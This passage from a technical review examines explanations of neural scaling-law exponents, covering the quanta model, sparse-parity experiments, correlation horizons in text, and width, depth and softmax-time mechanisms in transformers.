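This is Hutter's exponent, and his learner is the case τ = 1. A higher threshold gives a less noisy curve. The exponent is smaller for data than for parameters because each additional quantum requires the same number of parameters but appears less often in the data than the one before. At α = 0.4, doubling the network doubles the number of quanta, while doubling the data increases it by only 64%.

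Training in a single pass gives the same exponent if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. Here the network may have seen plenty of examples of a rare skill but still learn it slowly, because those examples make up so little of each batch.

Combining the formulas gives α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). Researchers can test this relation without identifying any quanta, but Michaud and colleagues found published exponents too scattered to settle whether it holds. The derivation also assumes that parameters and data each limit the number of quanta independently. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong in practice, because larger networks learn more from the same data.

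### Multitask sparse parity

To see whether the mechanism can work at all, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which the skills are separate. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 random task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it identifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network is never told which task bits belong to which subtask.

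Subtask i appears with frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so α is 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the data and the rarest about one example in 17,000. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets for the repeated-pass experiments ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common subtask to the rarest, and the average loss fell smoothly as an approximate power law, so a smooth scaling law can consist of many abrupt changes. Larger networks and larger training sets solved more subtasks in roughly the same order, although the order was noisier for network size.

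The exponents fit the theory less well. At α = 0.4, the predicted exponent in training steps is 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to rare subtasks being learned sooner than expected, since the time to learn each subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1).

That correction raises the prediction only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may account for the rest of the gap between the prediction and the measured value. With 500 subtasks, of which n are solved, the unsolved share of the data is proportional to n^(−0.4) − 500^(−0.4). This share falls faster than a power law and reaches zero when all 500 are solved. Between 5 and 50 solved subtasks, it falls with an average log-log slope of about 0.55. Combining that slope with the measured learning times gives an exponent of about 0.48, close to the measured value.

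When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the other exponents deviated from the predictions too. α_N was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suspect that a network's size affects how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. α_D was well above the prediction when α was small. They had stopped each run at its lowest test loss. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted. They therefore attribute the discrepancy in α_D to the stopping rule rather than the theory.

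These explanations are plausible, but the data were built to satisfy every premise about frequencies, and the predicted slope was still off by a factor of 1.5 in one case. For natural text, where nobody knows the frequencies in advance, a rough match or mismatch between the predicted and measured exponents is weak evidence for or against the theory.

### Why a network would learn common skills first

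Michaud and colleagues assumed the order of learning and the time each skill takes. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived both in a simplified model of the same task. Their model already contains a function that solves each subtask, and it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength is a product of two adjustable numbers, like the weights of two successive layers. As either number grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, so learning starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. The learned fraction of skill k after time t is

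r_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1)·e^(−η·p_k·t)),

where r_0 is the small starting value and η depends on the learning rate. Frequency and time enter only as the product p_k·t, so a skill half as common takes exactly twice as long. The exponents come out as Michaud and colleagues predicted for parameters, data and training time. If compute is divided optimally between model size and training time, the loss falls with the exponent α/(2+α).

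Real networks have to discover the functions that this model is given. To account for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill. It needed about 800 examples and 4 hidden neurons, and it learned 22 times more slowly than the model. Using these values, they closely predicted when each of five skills would appear as training time, data or width increased. The time at which the k-th skill emerged also grew as k^(1+α) in a small transformer.

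This is better evidence for the mechanism than a fitted slope, because measurements on one skill predicted the behaviour of others. The result also fits poorly with the learning times of p_k^(−0.81) that Michaud and colleagues measured, possibly because the optimisers differed. Michaud's group used Adam, which enlarges the updates of parameters with small gradients and could help the model learn rare skills, whereas Nam and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent.

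The network did not match the model perfectly. It took longer than the model to finish learning each skill because several neurons contributed at different speeds. It also learned less from the first few examples of a rare skill, perhaps because it treated them as noise, and it occasionally used its neurons for a rarer skill before a more common one.

Nam and colleagues' model assumes that skills cannot interfere with each other. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result without that assumption. The target function is a sum of many components, each depending on one direction in the input, and the p-th has strength p^(−β). Several neurons may move toward the same direction at first, but once one of them has learned it, that component no longer contributes to the error and the others can learn something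 else. The paper proves that the network learns each component in a sharp transition and that these transitions add up to a smooth power law.

A component of strength p^(−β) contributes p^(−2β) to the squared error, so 2β corresponds to 1 + α. The exponent in the network's width is then α, as in the quanta theory. If the learning rate is fixed, the exponent in training steps is 2α/(1+α), twice the quanta value, because the time to learn a component is inversely proportional to its strength rather than to its square. If the learning rate is tuned to the length of the run, the exponent is α/(1+α), as in the quanta theory. The choice of learning rate can therefore change the exponent in training steps by a factor of two even when the skills and their importance stay the same.

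Ren and colleagues also found that the order depends on the neurons' initial directions as well as the components' strength. A component is learned earlier if some neuron happens to point roughly in its direction at the start, so a weaker component can be learned before a stronger one. The proof covers only random Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions and components hard enough to have a long initial plateau.

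The order of learning also matters when memory is the constraint. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) analyses a memory that stores pairs of items, such as a phrase and the word that follows it, on top of one another in a single m-by-m matrix. Each item is a random vector with m coordinates. Because the stored pairs interfere, the matrix can hold only about m of them. If it stores only the most common pairs, the error falls as m^(−α), the best rate any weighting of the pairs can achieve.

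Two other ways of filling the matrix do much worse. Storing every pair with equal weight overloads the matrix and makes recall fail unless m is comparable to the number of pairs. Weighting each pair by its frequency gives an error that falls as m^(−α/(2(1+α))), so at α = 1 the exponent is 0.25 instead of 1. Cabannes and colleagues note that a single training step on a large batch produces this frequency-weighted arrangement. A network with limited capacity therefore does best when it learns common skills completely before rare ones, but training does not automatically follow that order.

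Their error of m^(−α) is for an m by m matrix, which has m² entries, so α_N would be α/2 if every entry counted as a parameter. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) removes this factor of 2 with a more efficient memory, a small feed-forward network that can hold a number of associations nearly proportional to its size. It also proves that no memory of the same size can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For independent facts, then, α_N is at most α, and it will be smaller if the network stores its facts less efficiently.

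### Skills that build on other skills

All these models treat skills as independent, but real skills often build on one another. Long multiplication requires addition, and following an argument about a chess position requires knowing how the pieces move. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that quanta might form a hierarchy of dependencies instead of a simple list.

In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and other co-authors extended the parity task to study this by letting more than one control bit be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits in the active subtasks, so two three-bit subtasks combine into one six-bit subtask.

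The difference in difficulty is large because 100 task bits contain about 160,000 possible sets of three but 1.2 billion possible sets of six. A network that has already learned the two simple subtasks can avoid most of that search by combining their answers. How soon it learns the composite skill depends on whether it has learned the subtasks as well as on how often the skill is used, so it may learn a common composite skill only after a rarer subtask.

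*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) builds a tree of small parities joined with NAND, a logical operation that is false only when both inputs are true. Joining them with parity would only produce a bigger parity, so the hierarchy would not be essential to the task. With NAND, moving a parity to a different level of the tree generally changes the correct answer, so the network cannot reduce the tree to one large parity. The losses on individual tasks still fall in distinct steps, and their weighted average still looks smooth.

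Dependencies between skills can also prevent a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model, in which a single feature determines the label, with artificial data generated by several layers of rules. In the basic version of such data, the error stays high until there are enough examples, then falls along an S-shaped curve. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of layers. The quanta theory produces a power law because a network can benefit from each skill as soon as it learns it. If most skills were useless without many others, calculating α_D would require knowing which skills depend on which, as well as how often each is used.

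### What counts as one skill

The most basic objection is that "quantum" has no formal definition. Michaud and colleagues describe it as an indivisible computational module but give no test of indivisibility. Continuing a numbered list could be one quantum or one for every number, and knowing the capitals of Europe could count once or several dozen times. The choice changes the list of use frequencies, whose exponent is α. Cabannes and colleagues raise a related problem for their own theory, since a transformer can be seen as a single large memory or as a combination of many smaller ones.

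The lack of a definition also makes the theory hard to refute. On most tokens, the loss improves at several model sizes rather than in one jump. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and attribute the gradual improvement to several quanta that each help a little. But enough small quanta can reproduce any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

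Nam and colleagues define a skill exactly. In their model, it is a function that gives the right answer on one subtask and zero on all others. This makes skills mathematically similar to the modes of a spectrum, with use frequency in place of the eigenvalue. However, each skill applies to its own separate set of inputs, whereas a mode usually extends over many, and a network learns a skill abruptly. The definition works only because the experimenters divided the task into subtasks themselves. For natural text, someone would have to find the division inside a trained network. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by grouping tokens with similar gradients, but they estimated that the resulting exponent was uncertain by at least 0.2, more than twice the value of α they were trying to explain.

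## Using longer context as training text grows

In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a model trained on more text can use tokens further back, and each extension removes some of the uncertainty about the next token. They derive α_D from two measurements of how strongly the words of a text depend on earlier words. This dependence is fairly easy to measure, whereas nobody has a reliable way to count how often a language model needs each of its skills.

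### Two measurements

Suppose that a reader sees the last n tokens of a text and has to guess the next. The conditional entropy H_n is the average uncertainty that remains, which is also the lowest loss any predictor with n tokens of context can reach. Claude Shannon made an early estimate for English by asking people to guess letters. The uncertainty kept falling up to about 100 letters of context, as Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) recount in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit as a power law,

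H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ),

where H∞ is the uncertainty left with unlimited context, and so equals the irreducible loss.

The other measurement concerns pairs of tokens. For two tokens a and b, the correlation at separation n is

C_ab(n) = P(a, then b n positions later) − P(a)·P(b).

It is zero if the two tokens occur independently, and positive if, say, "umbrella" makes "rain" more likely ten tokens later. Cagnetta and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which gives a table of 67 million such numbers for each separation. They summarise each table by its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the strongest single pattern in it, and assume that this value falls as n^(−β).

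### From correlations to the exponent

A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. A frequency estimated from D tokens has a random error of about D^(−1/2), so a correlation at separation n stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), apart from constants. This takes an amount of text proportional to n^(2β). Solving for n gives the prediction horizon, the longest stretch of preceding text that the model has enough data to use:

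n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

(Cagnetta and colleagues write P for the number of training tokens.) If the model makes full use of the tokens within the horizon and none of those beyond it, its loss is H_n at n = n*. Therefore

L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. TinyStories has γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted α_D is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. WikiText has γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives 0.265/1.88, or 0.141. On TinyStories, ten times as much text should make the horizon 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss by about 35%.

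The assumption of full use can be relaxed. Suppose that once a model has enough text to detect correlations at some distance, its remaining error from tokens at that distance falls as D^(−δ). Adding up these errors over the whole horizon gives

α_D = min(δ, γ/(2β)).

If δ is the larger of the two, learning within the horizon is fast, and the exponent depends only on the statistics of the text. If δ is smaller, the model detects distant correlations long before it has learned to use nearby tokens well, and the exponent is δ, which depends on the architecture.

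### Why pairs of tokens might be enough

Artificial languages give a reason to think that the correlation between two single tokens can be a good guide to what a model can learn from a whole passage. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced one such language, the Random Hierarchy Model, a simple grammar with several levels. Generation starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a group of s symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after L levels the result is a string of s^L tokens. Every hidden symbol has m interchangeable rules, much as a noun phrase can take several forms.

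Tokens close together often come from the same low-level symbol, while distant tokens share only a remote ancestor. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated that the correlation between two tokens weakens by a factor of m with each level up to their common ancestor, while the distance between them grows by a factor of s. Over many levels, the correlation therefore falls with distance as a power law with β = log m/log s. Without a hierarchy, correlations can fall exponentially instead, as they do in a Markov process, where the next token depends only on the current state (*Deep Latents, Long Memory*, 2026).

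A network can also use the correlations to learn the grammar. Groups of tokens that stand for the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the token to be predicted, so the network can recognise them as synonyms. It can then treat the hidden symbols as tokens and look for synonyms one level up. This takes far less data than counting strings. With 32 symbols, 8 rules for each and groups of two, the grammar can produce about 10^15 strings of 16 tokens, and a model that counted strings would have to see them all. Detecting the correlations across the same 16 tokens takes about 90 million examples.

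When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers to predict the last token of such strings, the loss fell in steps, each corresponding to one more level of the grammar, at roughly the dataset sizes they had calculated. Each level helps by itself in next-token prediction, unlike in classifying whole strings, so the steps can add up to a power law. Cagnetta and Wyart then split text from Shakespeare and Wikipedia into single characters and measured β ≈ 1.4. Models with longer context windows kept improving up to larger amounts of text, as expected from this value.

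Even in the artificial grammar, the correlation horizon does not limit every network. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* that convolutional networks have twice the exponent of transformers on the same data. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so it can apply a synonym learned near the end of the string everywhere else. Learning each further level then takes m times as many examples instead of m² times as many. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position lost this advantage after the first two steps. The 2026 theory was tested only on models that fit the slower rule, and the researchers who proposed it say that the convolutional advantage may not carry over to natural language.

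### Measuring γ and β

Finding β requires only counting. For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a line to the correlations at 15 separations between 1 and 200 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. They fitted only the first, using six separations, because their models' horizons fell in that range. They also ignored a bump in the correlations at about ten tokens.

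Counting token sequences does not work for estimating γ, because there are more than 500 billion possible sequences of just three tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models instead. A model's average loss with n tokens of context cannot fall below H_n, and it approaches H_n as the training text grows. They took the loss curve of the model trained on the most text and fitted the part that had stopped changing as the training text grew. On TinyStories, this part covered contexts of 1 to 16 tokens. On WikiText, it was so short that the central value of γ rests on three points.

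The theory therefore requires a trained model to predict how models improve, so it is less independent than the formula suggests. The argument is not circular, because γ describes how one model's loss varies with context, while α_D describes how loss varies between models trained on different amounts of text. Other architectures also gave consistent curves on TinyStories, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which predicts by looking up matching passages in the training text.

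### The slopes and the collapse

To measure α_D, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model on each amount of text, making many passes over it and tuning the training settings each time. Most of the models were GPT-2-style transformers with 98 million parameters. On WikiText, they used models with up to 600 million parameters and checked whether a larger network lowered the loss, so that only the amount of data would limit it.

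| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α_D, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α_D, longest fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The predictions agree well with the measurements, with no parameters adjusted to fit them. The slope of LLaMA-style models on TinyStories was also compatible with the prediction. But the errors on the predictions are single standard errors, while the measured ranges are 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19 and would include the value predicted for TinyStories. Most of this uncertainty comes from β. On TinyStories, the measured slope also falls gradually as larger datasets are added to the fit, which Cagnetta and colleagues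 expect once the horizon nears the model's maximum context.

Both γ and the measured α_D come from straight-line fits to the whole loss, with no irreducible part subtracted. They can still be compared fairly with each other, because if the loss depends on D only through the horizon, its slope in D is its slope in n divided by 2β, whether or not one subtracts a constant. But because these fits include the irreducible loss, 0.185 and 0.141 should be compared with the 0.095 of Kaplan's group, not with the Chinchilla value of 0.28 or the one-third that Liu and Gore propose for the reducible loss.

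A more detailed test uses the loss at each context length separately. A model needs about n^(2β) tokens of text before it can use n tokens of context, and its loss then settles towards a level proportional to n^(−γ). The learning curves for different n should therefore have the same shape:

L_n(D) = n^(−γ) · ℓ(D/n^(2β)),

where ℓ is one function for all n. On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 16 tokens of context should be the curve for 4 tokens, moved to 11.5 times as much text and lowered by 36%.

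For the GPT-2-style models, the rescaled curves fell onto one another on both datasets. This is stronger evidence than the slope, because an entire family of curves has to line up when rescaled with two numbers measured beforehand. The match became worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its error range, or γ outside 0.31 to 0.34 on TinyStories and 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiText. However, they judged the match by eye.

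The LLaMA-style models were an exception. Their curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this and stress that the overall slope still fits. That is not entirely reassuring, because the β that best lines up the individual curves would imply an α_D of 0.25, which is the wrong slope for their average.

### Whether learning within the horizon is fast

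The formula also requires δ to be larger than γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, using contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, they kept only models trained on at least ten times the text needed to detect the correlations, so any further improvement had to come from better use of tokens already within the horizon. The loss approached its limit faster than D^(−0.185) at all 12 lengths.

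The result supports the premise, but δ depends on the limit H_n, which isn't known exactly. For each curve, the paper uses the value of H_n that makes the log-log plot straightest. A higher assumed limit always gives a steeper line, so a modest error in H_n could change δ considerably. The test also covers only one architecture and one dataset.

They expect the premise to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count word sequences. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and these methods cannot group contexts that mean the same thing. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) reports that, on data from the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input length for shallow networks but only polynomially for deep ones. This expectation distinguishes the theory from the spectral one, whose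 exact results concern kernel methods.

### A route from word frequencies

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, connects the entropy of text to α_D without using a correlation horizon. Like Hutter, he starts from Zipf's law, here with frequencies that fall with rank k as k^(−a), where a is above 1. The number of different items in a text of D tokens then grows as D^(1/a), which is Heaps' law. If every new item brings information that the earlier text did not contain, the total entropy of the text includes a part that grows at least as fast. This is Hilberg's hypothesis. The new information per token shrinks as D^(1/a − 1), and since no model can know it in advance, the reducible loss cannot fall any faster:

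α_D ≤ 1 − 1/a.

H_n − H∞ also measures the new information per token after n tokens, so the bound in the notation above is α_D ≤ γ. Roughly, a model trained on D tokens cannot predict better than an ideal reader who has all D tokens as context. The exponents Cagnetta and colleagues measured easily satisfy the bound, and their formula gives a value of α_D below γ whenever β is greater than one half.

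Dębowski's example is an artificial text called the Santa Fe process, which is essentially the stream of labelled items that Hutter's memorising learner faces. If the items occur independently, α_D equals the bound. So a text can satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis without having any grammar, and a power law in H_n is not by itself evidence of hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues call the construction highly stylised and doubt that it captures the long-range dependencies of language. Dębowski notes that he does not need their assumption about correlations to derive neural scaling from Hilberg's hypothesis. Without that assumption, however, he obtains a bound on the exponent in general and its value only in special cases.

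### Longer horizons and other kinds of text

At Cagnetta and colleagues' largest dataset sizes, the horizon was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. With β = 0.88, ten thousand times as much text would lengthen a horizon of 30 tokens to about 5,600. The prediction for such models therefore depends on whether both power laws continue that far.

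There is some evidence that they do for γ. Lufkin and colleagues measured how much the losses of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 models on books and scientific documents fell each time the context doubled. If H_n follows a power law, this gain also falls as n^(−γ), and the unknown H∞ cancels out. The gain followed a power law over three orders of magnitude of context length, with exponents of 0.27 to 0.38, close to the two values of γ from much shorter contexts. But the exponent depended on the model used to measure it. For books it was 0.29 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.36 with the 70-billion one, a far larger difference than the error of 0.003 on γ for TinyStories. With β at 0.88, exponents of 0.27 to 0.38 correspond to an α_D of 0.15 to 0.22.

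β is less likely to stay constant, since the slope of the WikiText correlations already changes at about 32 tokens. A model with a longer horizon would need a different β, so its α_D should change too.

Some kinds of text have no single γ. In computer code, Lufkin and colleagues found that the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand characters, then declined. In proofs in the formal language Lean, the gain peaked at a few hundred characters. The formula γ/(2β) cannot be applied to such data as it stands, although the underlying idea of a growing horizon might still work. Ordinary prose may be more uniform. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier sentences on a prediction falls roughly as the inverse of their distance, with nearly the same exponent in ten corpora from six language families. If γ and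 β are equally stable, prose in different languages should have similar values of α_D.

The theory does not predict α_N because it assumes a network large enough to exploit every correlation detectable in the data. The derivation does not determine how long a context a smaller network could use.

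## Exponents fixed by the network and the loss function

Cagnetta and colleagues derive α_D from the text alone. In a position paper of June 2026, Liu and Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue instead that the exponents of current language models come from the way transformers store features, stack layers and turn scores into probabilities. If they are right, different training text would change the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents. They call a set of models that share the same exponents a universality class, a term from physics, where very different materials can have the same exponents near a phase transition.

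Their formula for the loss is

L = L∞ + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3).

The width m is the number of coordinates in the vector that represents each token, and the depth ℓ is the number of layers. Training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so it is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. Each of the three terms has its own mechanism, and none of the mechanisms needs a power law in the data. (Barkeshli and colleagues also obtained power laws from transformers trained on random graphs.)

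### Width and the crowding of features

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with vectors of at most several thousand coordinates. An m-dimensional space has only m mutually perpendicular directions, so the model must either drop most of these features or let their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Liu and colleagues studied this choice in a small network adapted from one built at Anthropic. Each input is a list of n features. Feature i is present with probability p_i and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 2. The network gives each feature a vector W_i, uses these vectors to compress the list into m numbers, and is trained to reconstruct the list from those numbers. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

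Weight decay let the experimenters change the degree of superposition without changing the data. This training setting normally shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With positive decay, the vectors of rare features shrink to zero and roughly the m most common features each get their own direction, which is weak superposition. Negative decay pushes every vector towards length 1, so the network represents all the features with overlapping directions, which is strong superposition.

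Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features left out. If p_i ∝ i^(−a) with a above 1, the sum over all features beyond the m-th gives

L ∝ m^(−(a−1)).

This is the same calculation as in the quanta theory, with features in place of skills. Liu and colleagues write α for a, while Michaud and colleagues use α for a − 1. Only power-law frequencies produced a power law in the loss.

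Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When feature j is present, the reconstruction of feature i includes a false signal W_i·W_j, which adds about (W_i·W_j)² to the loss. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a model of width m, a unit vector pointing in a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/m with any other. Careful packing hardly reduces the interference, because when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions, the largest squared overlap cannot be below about 1/m. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/m.

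To test this, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They made the feature frequencies fall exponentially, as a power law with a = 1.2, or linearly. Under strong superposition, the exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, respectively. Raising the average number of features present in each input increased the loss proportionally but didn't change the exponent. Liu and Gore expect data to affect the loss this way in general.

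The exponent is not always 1, however. The data set it when feature frequencies fall steeply. An m-dimensional space can hold only about m²/2 vectors with overlaps as small as 1/√m, so the rarest features overlap much more. The total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2 falls as m^(−2(a−1)). In the experiments, the exponent was close to 2(a − 1) once a exceeded about 1.5, so at a = 2 it was about 2.

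Liu and colleagues observe that the exponent is the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), but acknowledge that they cannot derive this. The result is puzzling because when two power laws are added, the one with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. They suggest that when feature frequencies fall steeply, training concentrates on removing interference among the most common features, so that the 1/m term becomes negligible.

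For tokens, a is close to 1, well inside the range where strong superposition gives a width exponent of 1. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the other features a language model represents. If the quanta theory were right about their frequencies and its α were the Chinchilla value of 0.34, a would be only 1.34. The width exponent would then be 0.34 under weak superposition and 1 under strong superposition.

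### Overlaps and losses in open models

Liu and colleagues looked for the geometry and the exponent in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the output matrix, which turns a model's final vector into a score for every token. No token's vector had shrunk to zero, which they take as a sign of strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, with considerable scatter. Across four collections of text, the loss followed a power law in width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

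These results fit the theory but do not isolate the mechanism. Random vectors would have the same average overlaps. The loss fit has 18 adjustable numbers, 16 of them constants for different combinations of model family and text. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the exponent of 0.91 includes the effect of depth. Liu and colleagues accept this and argue that width and depth probably have effects of similar size, because developers keep the two fairly balanced.

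Liu and colleagues also leave open why language models end up in strong superposition. Developers usually train these models with positive weight decay, which suppresses superposition in the toy model. They suspect that the cross-entropy loss counteracts weight decay by rewarding a model for giving even rare tokens a vector that points away from the others.

### Depth and the averaging of errors

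Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways adding layers could lower the loss. The layers could build increasingly abstract features, as a network might when learning the artificial grammars of Cagnetta and Wyart. They could follow a smooth path from input to output in smaller steps. Or many layers could make similar, imperfect estimates whose errors partly cancel.

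If a network's ℓ layers average out independent errors, the exponent is 1. The mean error has a typical size of 1/√ℓ, and near its minimum the loss grows as the square of the error, so L ∝ 1/ℓ. If the layers instead take smaller steps along a smooth path as depth increases, the exponent is larger. Each step has length 1/ℓ and an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would then divide this part of the loss by eight instead of two.

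Both exponents appeared in experiments where networks of 6 to 48 layers were trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When every layer of the large network had its own random weights, the exponent was close to 1. When all its layers shared weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to about 3 as training converged. If the large network's output probabilities were sharply peaked, training was too slow to converge and the exponent stayed near 1. An exponent of 1 is therefore not enough to identify averaging.

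For further evidence, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia turns a token's vector. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned 99.6% of tokens by similar small angles. The rest, mainly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. Across the Pythia models, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to a model's depth. Successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path they would be aligned. OPT and Qwen2.5 models behaved similarly.

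This is evidence against the idea that each additional layer adds a new level of abstraction. Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition, in which different groups of layers do different things and averaging happens within each group. For example, when a Pythia model completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is, an earlier group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the building and a later group seems to select "Seattle".

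In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that so many layers do similar work because of attention, the operation that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token. Their model was given pairs of inputs and labels and had to average the labels of the two inputs most similar to a new one. With ordinary attention, the loss approached its limit roughly as 1/ℓ for every data spectrum they tried. With linear attention, which cannot single out particular tokens, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. On an easier task that required copying a single label, linear attention produced power laws in depth, with exponents that depended on the spectrum. Ordinary attention solved that task with one layer.

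The contrast suggests that linear models may exaggerate the importance of the spectrum. But the averaging explanation is partly circular, because the main experiments build averaging into the design. The representation of the context stays fixed from layer to layer, so each layer makes its own prediction from the same information, and the output is the mean of these predictions. Peng and colleagues report similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling in versions closer to a standard transformer.

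### Training time and peaked distributions

The time exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores, called logits, into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so it never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. The model has to keep moving the logits further apart to get close to 1. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long this takes.

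Suppose a model already ranks the possible next tokens correctly and only the scale of its logits, measured by their standard deviation σ, is still too small. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits, divided by σ. The second token keeps a probability of about e^(−σΔ) relative to the first, so the model is noticeably unsure only if Δ is less than about 1/σ.
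2. If the data include close calls, with gaps all the way down to zero, the share of inputs with Δ below 1/σ is proportional to 1/σ. The loss comes almost entirely from these inputs, so L ∝ 1/σ.
3. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/σ². Gradient descent increases σ at a rate proportional to this slope, so dσ/dτ ∝ 1/σ².
4. It follows that σ³ grows in proportion to τ. Therefore σ ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3).

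Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. In a single pass over the data with a constant learning rate and batch size, τ is proportional to D, which gives α_D = 1/3.

The derivation requires peaked target probabilities, some near-ties between likely outcomes, and logits still well below their final scale. An example of a near-tie in language might be "dog" and "cat" after "my favorite pet is a". If the target probabilities are nearly flat, the loss falls exponentially instead.

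Two experiments on similar data show most clearly what softmax changes. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network on inputs with a power-law spectrum and varied how steeply the spectrum fell. With softmax and cross-entropy, the exponent stayed at 1/3. When they removed softmax and trained on the squared error of the logits, the loss followed a power law only if the spectrum did, and the exponent depended on the spectrum. The data-dependent exponents of linear and kernel models may therefore not carry over to networks that learn peaked distributions with softmax.

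For language models, Liu and colleagues used saved checkpoints of four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the earliest checkpoints and fitted a power law in τ plus a constant for each model. Liu and Gore report freely fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. With the constants subtracted, the curves of all four models fell onto one line. OLMo-2 models gave similar results.

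Michaud and colleagues had found far smaller exponents on Pythia's training curves. Part of the difference probably comes from the constant that Liu and colleagues subtract, and part from their use of τ instead of steps. Late steps have low learning rates and add little to τ, so the curve is steeper when plotted against τ.

One observation did not fit the original account. The scale of Pythia's output logits grew roughly as τ^(1/3) for a while and then stopped growing, although the loss kept falling at the predicted rate. The February paper attributed the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, but it had no derivation for them.

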